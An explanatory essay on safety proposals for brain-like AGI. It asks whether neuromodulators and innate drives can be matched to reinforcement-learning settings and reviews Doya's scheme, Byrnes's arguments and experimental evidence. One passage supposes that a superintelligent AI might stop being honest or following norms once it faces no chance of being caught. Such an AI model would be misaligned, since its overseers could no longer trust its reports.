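# Mapping brain quantities onto the settings of brain-like AI

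## What does it mean to keep a brain-like AI "inside the human range"?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can figure things out and get things done about as broadly as people can). It would run on the main learning and motivation algorithms of the human brain, though nobody knows exactly what those are. Whole brain emulation, by contrast, would simulate a particular person's brain in detail, and today's large language models start out by learning to imitate human text. Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has lived with, so people who work on the safety of brain-like AGI often hope that, if the machine were similar enough to a human, evidence about humans might apply to it too.

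The idea has looser and stricter versions. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) proposes a loose one, in which researchers base their expectations about AGI safety, and their ways of measuring it, much more on the intelligence of animals and humans. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed numerical caps on a machine's memory and computing power, set at or below estimated human limits. The strictest version would measure many quantities in people and require the machine's corresponding values to fall inside the human range, meaning the spread of values in a stated sample of people. These quantities might include the levels of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how large numbers of neurons respond and learn), the rate of synaptic plasticity (lasting change in the strength or number of connections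 between neurons), the neuron count and the strengths of innate drives.

The first problem is what "corresponding" means. A machine has no dopamine, and the quantities it does have may or may not do the same job.

### What there is to compare

We can distinguish four parts of a learning system. Its *weights* are the numbers that change as it learns, and researchers usually treat them as the analogue of synapse strengths. Its *settings*, or hyperparameters, control how it learns or acts, and its designers fix or schedule them in advance. Its *architecture* is the plan of its components and how they connect. Its *reward function* is the rule that scores events, and the system learns to do whatever raises that score.

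Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, treats the reward function as central. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of a future brain-like AGI, where programmers can put whatever they like. The human counterpart is a set of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He holds that the cortex starts life with no useful content and learns nearly everything. He also argues that learning alone does not produce good motives, giving the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

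In this picture, the designers choose the architecture, the settings and the reward function, and the AI learns its weights from experience. A check of the design against the human range would therefore cover the first three but not the weights. That seems sensible, since an adult's synapses reflect one person's experiences and nobody proposes to match them one by one. But this division assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, a disputed claim that Byrnes himself expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject. If they are right, evolution has put part of human nature into the brain's starting weights, and a check that left out the weights would miss it.

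Plasticity does not correspond exactly to network weights either. Neuroscientists count any durable, triggered change in the brain as plasticity, including changes in gene expression and in the insulation around nerve fibres. Byrnes compares these changes to the "mutable variables" of a computer program, which include network weights but also values such as a player's health in a video game.

### A learner with two levers

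Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A very small example has all the settings that later comparisons with the brain will need. An agent (the thing that acts) faces two levers, left and right. For each lever it stores one number, V, its current estimate of how much reward a pull will bring. After each pull it updates the number for the lever it pulled:

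V ← V + αδ

The arrow means "replace the old value with". The symbol δ is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent got and what it expected, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the gap the agent closes at once. The error itself is

δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V′ is the estimated value of whatever situation comes next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each time step of delay.

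Suppose that nothing follows a pull, so V′ is 0, and that the left lever gives a reward of 1 every time. With α at 0.1 and V starting at 0, the first pull produces an error of 1 and moves V to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and moves V to 0.19. After ten pulls, V is about 0.65. With α at 0.5, V would reach 0.75 after only two pulls, but a single unrewarded pull would then halve it. With a high learning rate, the agent learns faster, but a run of luck can mislead it more easily.

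The discount factor, γ, matters when rewards are delayed. If the right lever gives no reward itself but opens a door, and a reward of 1 follows one step later, the lever's value climbs towards 0.9 when γ is 0.9. If the reward came ten steps later, the value would climb only towards 0.35. Raising γ to 0.99 would bring that ten-step value up to 0.90.

The agent still has to choose. A common method is the softmax rule:

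P(left) = e^(βV_L) / (e^(βV_L) + e^(βV_R))

Here P(left) is the probability of pulling the left lever, V_L and V_R are the two stored values, and e is the constant 2.718…. The inverse temperature, β, sets how consistently the agent picks the option it values more. If V_L is 0.6 and V_R is 0.4, an agent with a β of 0 picks left half the time, one with a β of 1 picks it 55% of the time, and one with a β of 10 picks it 88% of the time.

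So this agent has two weights (the stored values), three settings (α, γ and β), a trivial architecture and a reward function that determines r. Byrnes has in mind a much richer system that also learns a model of the world and plans with it, but it would need settings of this kind too. Some researchers have proposed that individual neuromodulators act as individual settings.

Even here, a careless comparison can go wrong because "learning rate" has two meanings. The *behavioural learning rate* is the fraction of a prediction error by which a person's or machine's expectation moves after one outcome, and researchers estimate it from choices. The *optimiser learning rate* is the multiplier on each change to a machine's weights. In the lever agent the two rates are the same number, because its expectations are its weights. In a large network they differ, because the network computes each expectation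 from millions of weights.

The value of the inverse temperature, β, depends on the unit used for rewards. An agent with a β of 10 and rewards in dollars behaves exactly like one with a β of 0.1 and rewards in cents. A β of 10 therefore can't be compared with a human range until the reward unit is stated.

### Two arguments for trusting the machine

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes describes the potential benefits of making an AI humanlike. One of his two paths is the "social-instinct AGI", in which researchers would work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, probably edit them, and install them in the machine. Because nobody would have specified the machine's goals directly, confidence in it would come from knowing the process that produced them. Byrnes then distinguishes two ways to argue that such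 a machine would behave well.

The easy argument depends on the AGI being "inside the human distribution in every respect". If it is, whatever we observe about human behavior will also hold for the AGI. We don't need a theory of the mind, just as an insurer doesn't need a theory of driving to price a new driver's insurance.

The hard argument starts from an understanding of exactly how innate social instincts combine with life experience to form moral intuitions. Designers could then work out which features of the instincts and the experience have which effects, and build accordingly. Byrnes leaves a placeholder for this understanding, a whole textbook that nobody has written yet.

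Byrnes expects the easy argument to be unavailable, and he kept that view when he revised neighbouring parts of the post in January 2026. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists are also unlikely to reverse-engineer the social instincts completely; he thinks a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. The AGI could also have ten times more virtual neurons than would fit in a skull. And its designers might leave the human range on purpose, by setting schadenfreude to zero and compassion higher than has been seen in any person. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) adds human culture and human speed to the list of things that have always accompanied human instincts and would be missing or different for an AGI.

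The easy argument depends entirely on the words "in every respect". An inference from a population to a new case works if the case belongs to the population or differs from it only in ways that don't matter. Knowing which differences don't matter requires at least part of the theory that the hard argument needs. So if a machine matches people in only nine respects out of ten, the easy argument does not keep nine tenths of its strength. Two lever agents could have the same α, γ and β as an ordinary person, while one of them has a reward function that rewards hurting the other. That agent would learn at a human pace and choose with human consistency, but these similarities would give us no reassurance.

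Matching the settings could still be worth the effort. Each confirmed match leaves one less difference to account for in the hard argument, and researchers can use each known mismatch to decide where to look. Matching plays a more modest role here than in the easy argument, and the objection that no AGI will ever be human in every respect doesn't apply to it.

Even if the easy argument worked, it might not deliver a safe AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that humans wage war, reason with systematic biases and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and that naively replicating human neural architecture would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. It proposes copying selectively, guided by defined safety objectives. That may well be wise, but it gives up the easy argument, because a mind with human compassion and no human cruelty would be new, and the record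 of human behaviour would not straightforwardly describe it.

### Reasoning from human likeness

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a fuller case for relying on the resemblance in their 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. By "neuromorphic" they meant an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that thinking of such a machine as a person is appropriate, and even crucial, although writers on AI usually warn against it. They also suggested that drives promoting social interaction might be essential to the growth of cognitive abilities, as well as offering a focal point for human-friendly outcomes. If so, a designer could not leave out the social drives and still get the same intelligence.

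According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the practical benefit is that designers could use their extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan a good training programme. *Two paths forward* describes a possible programme in which the team would first install reverse-engineered social instincts and then raise the AGI in something like a loving human family. Byrnes finds the paper "generally quite reasonable" and agrees that reverse-engineering the instincts comes first. He thinks a family upbringing would probably work but doubts it is necessary or practical.

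Drawing up a list of dangers from what people know about jealousy or ambition requires only a rough likeness between the AI and a human, because the list can be useful even if it is incomplete. A promise of safety requires a much closer likeness, because it has to cover every danger. The literature review raises the objection that even an emulation of a human brain might behave less morally than the original, because its environment and abilities would be so different. A neuromorphic AGI might be less safe still, since it could lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep. But the review also reports the argument that proofs about any type of AGI will be hard to obtain. If that is right, neuromorphic AGI should be compared with other unproven designs.

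The co-authors have since moved in different directions. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a submission to the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, Jilk argues for a more humanlike AGI, one that is neuromorphic throughout, not just in perception, and that people raise and educate much like a human child.

Another of the four co-authors has grown more doubtful. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, they still endorse much of the paper's logic "but not the rather optimistic conclusions", and add that their endorsement was only partial in 2017, a compromise with the others. A comment below the post gives two reasons why the framing no longer seems adequate to align even a fairly human-like AGI. First, the AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. Second, even humans, who have those instincts, are not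 well aligned outside their particular societies, whose constraints would not apply to an AGI.

The second reason is more damaging to any check on settings, because it says the conclusion does not follow even if the settings match. Byrnes describes a similar worry in his 2026 notes, through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty and norm-following depend on at least a slim chance of getting caught, which a superintelligent machine would not face. The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake, and even care how they would look to a cartoon character. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time.

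In the post, the doubtful co-author also says that prosocial mechanisms are weak or absent in 5–10% of people, those whom others consider sociopathic or psychopathic. The post gives no source for this figure, which depends heavily on where one draws the line. But any sample broad enough to represent humanity will include some such people. An AI could therefore be inside the human range on every drive and still resemble someone whom no one would trust with power.

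### Three tests for a match

Before anyone argues about what a match would prove, there has to be a match. For a given pair of quantities, one in the brain and one in the machine, this comes down to three tests:

1. **Role.** Does the machine quantity play the same part in the machine as the biological one plays in the brain?
2. **Conversion.** Is there a conversion rule, a stated formula that turns the biological measurement into a machine value?
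3. **Effect.** When the values match under that rule, do they have the same effect?

The effect has to be a named one, since two quantities can agree in one consequence and differ in the next.

Vision offers a nearly ideal case. When a lamp flashes slowly, a person sees the separate flashes, but above a certain rate, called the flicker-fusion threshold, the light looks steady. This threshold is often around 60 flashes per second, though it varies with the lamp's brightness and the part of the retina the light hits. A video camera has a frame rate, the number of pictures it takes per second. Can that rate be "inside the human range"?

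The threshold and the frame rate pass the role test, because both limit how fast a light can change before the rest of the system loses track of the change. They can also be converted. To register a flash, the camera needs at least two frames per cycle, one for the bright part and one for the dark, so the fastest flicker it can follow is just under half its frame rate. Suppose the volunteers in some sample have thresholds between 50 and 65 flashes per second for a particular lamp (invented but plausible figures). The matching frame rates run from 100 to 130 per second, so a camera at 120 is in range and one at 240 is not.

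In the effect test, the camera and the volunteers face the same lamp, and the experimenter raises its flash rate to see whether the flicker disappears for both at about the same point. With an ordinary camera it may not. At 120 frames per second with short exposures, a lamp flashing 100 times per second appears in the video as a slow pulse, 20 times per second, because each frame catches the lamp at a slightly different stage of its cycle. A person would see steady light. The camera passes the test if a filter averages the incoming light over time before each frame is taken, roughly as the eye does. Even this simple example required specifying a sample and a lamp, applying a formula, running an experiment and correcting the camera.

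Other pairs fail earlier because the two quantities play different roles, even if they share a unit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons that peak at about 200 Hz with a microprocessor at about 2 GHz, but they concede that "clock speed" does not describe the brain accurately, because the brain has no central clock.

Long-term storage plays a broadly similar role in people and machines, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy convert between the two at one bit per synapse, which gives the human brain at most about 10¹⁵ bits. They don't use this figure as the machine's limit, because an AGI might store information far more concisely than a brain does and so hold much more knowledge in the same number of bits. They call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, since that is roughly enough for an offline copy of the English Wikipedia. Their recommended cap is therefore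 at least ten thousand times below the human figure.

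## Does each neuromodulator correspond to one setting of a learning algorithm?

The computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya made the best-known attempt to tie individual neuromodulators to individual settings. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), he matched four neuromodulators with four symbols from the equations of the lever agent, and he developed the idea in a 2002 paper. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, rank his scheme among the earliest and most influential of its kind, though they think it may be too simple. If the scheme holds, "serotonin in the human range" can describe even a machine that contains no serotonin. It means that the machine's discount factor should lie where human serotonin levels would put it.

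### One chemical, one symbol

Doya started from the problem that engineers had to tune the settings of learning robots by hand, usually by trial and error, because the values that work depend on the task and the surroundings. Yet even the most primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without anyone tuning them. He inferred that brains must adjust their own settings, an ability he called metalearning, and proposed that the neuromodulator systems do this.

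The anatomy makes it reasonable to guess that each neuromodulator corresponds to one setting. A setting such as the learning rate, α, is one number that applies throughout the learner, so a brain that adjusts it needs a way to send one signal nearly everywhere. The layout of the neuromodulator systems would allow this. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) describes them as small pools of neurons, numbering in the tens of thousands in a human, whose fibres spread from the brainstem and the base of the forebrain to broad areas of the brain.

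| Neuromodulator | Quantity in Doya's scheme | When it is high | When it is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | The outcome beat the expectation | The outcome fell short |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count almost in full | The agent takes what is near |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | The agent nearly always picks the option it values most | The agent often tries other options |
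| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New outcomes quickly replace old estimates | Estimates change slowly |

The best value of each setting depends on the situation. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives rules of thumb. To average over roughly the last N outcomes, α should be about 1/N. If a goal lies n steps away, γ should be about 1 − 1/n, so an agent twenty steps from food needs a γ of about 0.95. If γ is much closer to 1 than that, the agent takes longer to learn its predictions. An animal that could raise γ before a long wait, or α after a sudden change in its surroundings, would have an advantage over one with fixed settings.

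Dopamine differs from the other entries in the table because it corresponds to the error δ, which the learner computes after every event, rather than to a setting that a designer chooses. In the lever agent, δ shrank from pull to pull while α stayed the same. Two agents with identical settings will produce different errors if they have learned different things or have different reward functions. A human range for dopamine could therefore describe, at most, how strongly the signal responds to a given surprise.

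The discount factor, inverse temperature and learning rate are settings, but in Doya's scheme they change too, only more slowly, because metalearning adjusts them. A person would then have no single learning rate to compare with a machine's. We would need to know the person's learning rate in a specific situation or, better, the rule by which it changes between situations.

### Dopamine: an error, a backward look or a rate

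The classic evidence for dopamine as δ is that many dopamine neurons fire faster when a reward exceeds what the animal predicted, stay at their baseline rate when it matches, and slow down when it falls short. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) cites many such recordings, along with causal experiments using optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light.

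Some findings about dopamine have long been hard to fit into this account. Avery and Krichmar point out that dopamine neurons also respond to salient or new events that bring no reward, and that some dopamine-depleted animals performed tasks badly but still learned. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, went further and argued that a different theory fits much of the classic evidence equally well.

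In their theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back to see what came before it. If a tone preceded nine in ten rewards but only two in ten randomly chosen moments, the tone is probably related to the reward. Bayes' rule can convert this backward association (how often a tone came before a reward) into a forward prediction (how often a reward will follow a tone). On this account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning, and it looks like a prediction error only under certain conditions.

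The team devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in mice, in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where most researchers expected to find δ. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging 12 seconds. If dopamine were δ, the response should start high, because the first drops are a complete surprise, and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar, since they licked eagerly from the first drop.

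Another test is relevant to discounting. After mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone began, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. If γ were 0.9 per second, for example, the value of the tone should fall from 0.73 to 0.39, and the dopamine response to it should also fall. The mice learned the new delay quickly, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly.

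The two sides still disagree. Qian and colleagues later found that free rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue less when another cue signals them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) responds that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, which would produce the same result. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. If they are right, a machine's δ, which concerns only reward, corresponds to only part of what dopamine does.

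Researchers also dispute whether dopamine corresponds to an error or a learning rate. This is hard to settle because the lever agent changes its estimate by the product of the learning rate α and the error δ, so doubling either has the same effect. The two can be distinguished by sign, since an error can be negative, while a learning rate only makes a change larger or smaller.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, designed an experiment around this difference. Thirsty mice heard a tone and then received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever they did, but they collected it sooner if they were already licking. At the moment of reward, the researchers used light to roughly double the natural burst of dopamine. For five mice they did this only on trials when the mouse had been licking in anticipation,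 and for six others only on trials when it hadn't.

A mouse that is already licking can hardly collect the water faster than expected, but it can easily be slower, so its errors on those trials tend to be negative. Take an error of −0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, which together change the mouse's tendency to lick by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04 and the mouse learns to lick less. If extra dopamine instead adds 0.5 to the error, the error becomes 0.3, the change becomes +0.03 and the mouse learns to lick more. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

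The results were consistent with dopamine acting as a learning rate. Late in training, the dopamine response to the tone averaged 0.3 standard deviations in the mice that had received extra dopamine on licking trials and 2.6 in the mice that had received it on the other trials. The groups were small, but an error signal would not produce an effect in this direction.

The researchers then repeated the licking-trial version in four new mice, using longer, stronger stimulation several times the size of a natural burst. The effect reversed, and the mice licked more. Coddington and colleagues propose that very large bursts shift the error as well as the learning rate. They add that stimulation of this strength is common in their field, so some of the causal evidence for dopamine as δ may come from bursts larger than an ordinary reward produces. Dopamine's role seems to depend on how much of it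 there is, which makes it harder to match to a setting in a machine.

### Serotonin and waiting

The evidence that serotonin corresponds to the discount factor comes mostly from studies of waiting. OIST describes a 2011 experiment in which Miyazaki and colleagues found that serotonin neurons in rats fired faster while the rats kept waiting for a food pellet or a water spout. Several laboratories have since activated these neurons with light and found that this promotes waiting or persistence when rewards are delayed. In people, researchers can temporarily lower serotonin with a low-protein diet and a drink that lacks tryptophan, the amino acid the body uses to make it. Avery and Krichmar report that volunteers then tend to prefer small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones.

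A change in γ would explain all this. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35 now, so an agent will prefer an immediate reward of 0.5. If γ rises to 0.95, the distant reward is worth 0.60 now, so the agent will wait for it.

But an agent could also become more patient without any change in γ. Suppose γ stays at 0.95 and the wait itself is unpleasant, with a total cost of 0.2. Waiting is then worth only 0.40, so the agent takes the immediate 0.5. If serotonin cut the cost to 0.05, waiting would be worth 0.55 and the agent would wait. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could triple both rewards. An agent that only discounts would never change its choice, since tripling scales both options equally. The agent that dislikes waiting would switch to waiting, because its cost stays at 0.2 while the rewards grow.

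Other researchers have given serotonin different roles. *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, by Grossman, Bari and Cohen, presents a model in which the learning rate rises when recent prediction errors have been large. According to OIST's summary, they suggested that serotonin helps track those errors, which would mean it helps set α. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, published in 2002 like Doya's paper, makes a rival proposal that the background level of serotonin signals the long-run average rate of reward. Models of that kind usually subtract this average from each reward instead of discounting future rewards, so they have no γ for a machine to match.

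Doya has since moved towards a more complicated view. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, a 2021 review by Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, reports that serotonin's signals and effects differ substantially depending on which part of the brain its fibres reach. The brain may therefore have several serotonin levels with different effects, rather than a single level.

### What drugs do to people's choices

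Most of the experiments so far used rats or mice. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence in people. It pools 68 studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin in which healthy volunteers received either a treatment that changed one of these chemicals or a placebo before doing tasks with rewards or punishments.

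The table gives their results as standardised mean differences, which are the treated average minus the placebo average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The researchers reversed the sign for treatments that reduce or block a chemical, so a positive number always means that more of the chemical goes with more of the behaviour. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Behaviour | More dopamine | More serotonin |
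|---|---|---|
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, reward | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Discounting rewards for delay or effort | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
| Vigour in pursuing reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
| Holding back under threat of punishment | No clear effect | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.53), only in the six studies that tested each volunteer both with and without the treatment |

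On this evidence, Doya's scheme is about half right. More serotonin went with less discounting, and every serotonin study in that row used delays, which fits γ because γ sets how much delayed rewards are discounted. More dopamine went with better learning from reward, as expected if it carries δ. But serotonin also affected learning from punishment, and dopamine also affected vigour and, very slightly, discounting.

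The effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen volunteer with raised serotonin would be more patient than one on placebo about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only one volunteer's choices could infer very little about that person's serotonin.

The figures are also weaker evidence about settings than the row labels suggest, because "learning or sensitivity" combines how fast a person learns with how much the reward matters to them, which the equations keep separate. A learner with an α of 0.1 who feels a reward as 1 and a learner with an α of 0.05 who feels it as 2 both have an estimate of 0.1 after one pull of the lever. After ten pulls their estimates are 0.65 and 0.80, which are still hard to tell apart in noisy data, and they approach 1 and 2 only after many more. In the few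 studies that estimated the two separately, Mkrtchian and colleagues found no clear pattern for dopamine. More serotonin went with faster learning from punishment but lower sensitivity to it, though only a handful of studies support this.

The dopamine results also depend on a judgement call. A low dose of a drug that mimics dopamine can act mainly on receptors that reduce dopamine release, so Mkrtchian and colleagues counted some low doses as having the opposite of the drug's usual effect. When they classified those doses by the drug's usual effect instead, the effects on reward learning and discounting became negligible. Some of the drugs also act on noradrenaline, so it is hard to attribute the results to dopamine alone.

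An apparent change in the learning rate might be a change in something else, as one human experiment shows. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) tested levodopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine. Levodopa raised people's estimated learning rates when they avoided pain but not when they received it. If the drug had raised a single learning rate for all outcomes, the estimates should have risen in both cases. If it instead enlarged only the positive errors, a researcher who fitted the lever agent's update rule to people's choices would see the same pattern and could mistake it for a change in α.

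### Noradrenaline and the direction of the dial

Noradrenaline could plausibly control β by changing neurons' gain, the amount by which their output changes for a given change in input. In the softmax rule, β multiplies the stored values, so raising it magnifies the differences between options. Many studies have found that noradrenaline sharpens neurons' responses by increasing their gain. If neurons that favour different actions compete, higher gain should help the strongest win.

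Two schemes link noradrenaline to β in opposite directions, because they are based on different kinds of activity in noradrenaline neurons. These neurons fire both in brief bursts in response to events (phasic activity) and at a steadier background rate (tonic activity). Lee and colleagues summarise evidence that animals with strong bursts and low background activity tend to stick to the task, while animals with high background activity are distractible and try other things. Doya had the bursts in mind, so in his scheme more noradrenaline means a higher β and more consistent choices. Lee and colleagues use the background level, so in their scheme more noradrenaline means a lower β and more exploration.

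Even if we know that someone's noradrenaline is at the top of the human range, we therefore can't tell whether the matching machine should have a high or low β. An average over several minutes would mix the two kinds of activity.

Other theories link noradrenaline to detecting changes in the world. Yu and Dayan proposed that it signals unexpected uncertainty, the extra surprise that a change in the rules produces. In support, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Lawson and colleagues in which people with blocked noradrenaline did worse at learning associations when something unexpected happened. This role is closer to adjusting the learning rate, α, than the consistency of choice, and Avery and Krichmar mention a later model that assigns α to noradrenaline.

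Lee and colleagues have designed an experiment that could help answer this question. Mice would choose between two water spouts, and which spout was better would change from time to time. The researchers would use light to strengthen or weaken the noradrenaline burst at the start of each trial, within natural limits, and see whether choices became more or less random. Because they would continue the stimulation before and after each time the better spout changed, the same data should show whether the stimulation also affects learning. Their paper describes the design and expected results, but they had not yet run the experiment.

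### Acetylcholine and the learning rate

Steven Byrnes argues for Doya's remaining assignment in *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*. He begins with why a brain would need to vary its learning rate. Someone fighting a lion makes a series of life-or-death decisions and should remember as much as possible for next time. A high learning rate is less useful to someone sitting by a campfire, and it would tend to overwrite old memories and pick up random noise.

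He also gives two reasons why he thinks dopamine can't be the learning rate. Dopamine goes both above and below its baseline, whereas a learning rate should never be negative. And a system that learns to predict what it will see next has a learning rate but no reward prediction error. The later result from Coddington and colleagues somewhat weakens the first argument, because it is evidence that dopamine bursts sometimes do act as a learning rate.

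For acetylcholine itself, Byrnes gathers several kinds of evidence:

- Blocking one family of acetylcholine receptors causes severe anterograde amnesia, an inability to form new memories. A learning rate of zero would do the same.
- As far as he can tell, every part of the brain that learns has acetylcholine.
- In one study, researchers used light to stimulate acetylcholine fibres leading to the amygdala, and the animals learned faster.
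- People who took scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine, did worse on tasks that required new learning. As he reads the study, they did as well as usual on tasks that needed only working memory or the recall of things they already knew.

The scopolamine study is probably the most useful of these, because it separates learning from other uses of memory. But it also found slower reactions, which a lower learning rate would not explain. Byrnes, who says that he is no expert on acetylcholine and had only skimmed the literature, argues that such findings are to be expected because evolution is unlikely to produce a signal with only one effect. If fast reactions are useful at the same times as fast learning, the signal for one will come to control the other too. He isn't sure there is an answer to whether acetylcholine is "fundamentally" a signal for learning or for attention and arousal.

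His account also weakens the idea that a neuromodulator acts as a single setting for the whole brain. He has the impression that when a person attends to one part of the visual field, acetylcholine rises in the matching part of the visual system, with great precision in place and time. A machine that copied this would need different learning rates for its different parts, and those rates would have to change from moment to moment.

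Other theories give acetylcholine related but different roles. Yu and Dayan tie it to expected uncertainty, the variability that remains even when one knows the rules. Marshall and colleagues think it balances two explanations for a surprise, chance under the old rules or a change in the rules. Acetylcholine and dopamine also tend to move in opposite directions in the striatum, a region important for learning from reward, and Lee and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine may gate dopamine's effects there. The two would then not be independent settings, since the effect of changing one would depend on the level of the other.

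It is also possible that no neuromodulator freely sets the learning rate, α. In standard models of simple, predictable tasks, the modeller can choose α. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) finds instead that the time between rewards determines how much an animal learns from each one.

### Machines with artificial neuromodulators

An idea about neuromodulators can improve a machine even if it is wrong about the brain, so engineers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to settle these questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that engineers start with a hypothesis about which setting a neuromodulator controls and find out what that neuromodulator is thought to signal in the brain. The engineers then measure something analogous in the machine and write a formula that turns the measurement into a value for the setting.

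Their example agent has artificial versions of acetylcholine and noradrenaline. It uses two kinds of uncertainty about each option. E is what the agent doesn't know yet but could learn, and A is the luck that would remain however much it learned. To estimate E, the researchers train several copies of the agent and see how far their estimates disagree. The formulas are

α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average of E over the options)

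Just after the rewards have changed, E might be 3 and A might be 1. The learning rate α is then 0.75 and β is 0.33, so the agent learns fast and experiments freely. Once E falls to 0.1, α is 0.09 and β is 10, and the agent mostly repeats what works.

These formulas are conversion rules of a kind, but they start from the agent's own uncertainty, not the amount of a chemical in a brain. The unit of reward cancels out in the formula for α, which is a ratio, but not in the formula for β, which contains a variance that grows with the square of the unit. If the same rewards are counted in cents instead of dollars, the stored values become 100 times larger but E becomes 10,000 times larger, so the agent's choices become more random only because the unit changed.

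Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a five-lever version of the problem in which the payouts changed from time to time. Over 210 runs, they compared it with two standard methods, an ordinary softmax rule and one that gives a bonus to options the agent is unsure about. Their agent lost more just after each change but did better by the end of each period, and its total losses were lower. Versions that received the true uncertainties instead of estimates did better still. These results are good evidence that uncertainty is worth using to adjust α and β, but they are not evidence about whether acetylcholine and noradrenaline do the adjusting in people.

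Lee and colleagues stress that "this mapping is one choice" and that their recipe allows others. They give the agent no artificial serotonin because, they say, the evidence does not converge on one interpretation of what serotonin does. The agent adapts well, but it has no serotonin level to compare with the human range.

Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) depart further from Doya in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, describing a "many-to-one" relation in which several neuromodulators contribute to the same task. They want artificial networks to copy these interactions at several scales, from single connections to the whole network. As a demonstration, they combined dopamine-like reward processing with noradrenaline-like flexibility in a Go/No-Go task, where the network has to respond to one signal and withhold its response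 to another. They report that the combination improved performance.

In designs like these, "dopamine" and "noradrenaline" are names engineers give to variables. Each variable resembles the human chemical only to the extent that it has similar effects.

### A machine with two serotonin levels

Doya assigned the learning rate to acetylcholine. Avery and Krichmar cite later models that link it to serotonin or noradrenaline, and Coddington and colleagues link it to dopamine. Researchers have therefore linked all four chemicals to the same setting. One chemical can also correspond to more than one setting, since serotonin seems to affect both patience and learning from punishment.

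Suppose someone has measured serotonin in a thousand people and wants to know whether a machine falls inside their range. Under Doya's scheme, she would convert the measurements into a range of discount factors and check whether the machine's discount factor, γ, falls inside it. If dopamine also affects discounting, that conversion no longer works, because two people with the same serotonin level can have different discount factors. She would also need to know their dopamine levels, and perhaps many other things.

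Inferring a serotonin level from the machine's behavior is no easier. If the machine is unusually patient but also unusually slow to learn from punishment, its patience would correspond to high serotonin and its slow learning to low serotonin. Measuring the machine more carefully would not resolve this, because it contains no serotonin.

She could drop serotonin from the requirement and name the effects she cares about, for example that the machine should discount a week's delay about as much as people in some sample do. That can be tested, but it is a claim about patience that doesn't depend on serotonin. If she wants to keep serotonin in the requirement, the machine needs a variable that changes every setting serotonin changes in people, by the same amounts and in the corresponding parts of the system. To build it, she would need a full list of what serotonin does in each part of the human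 brain, and nobody has one.

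## Can neuromodulator levels be measured in people and converted into machine values?

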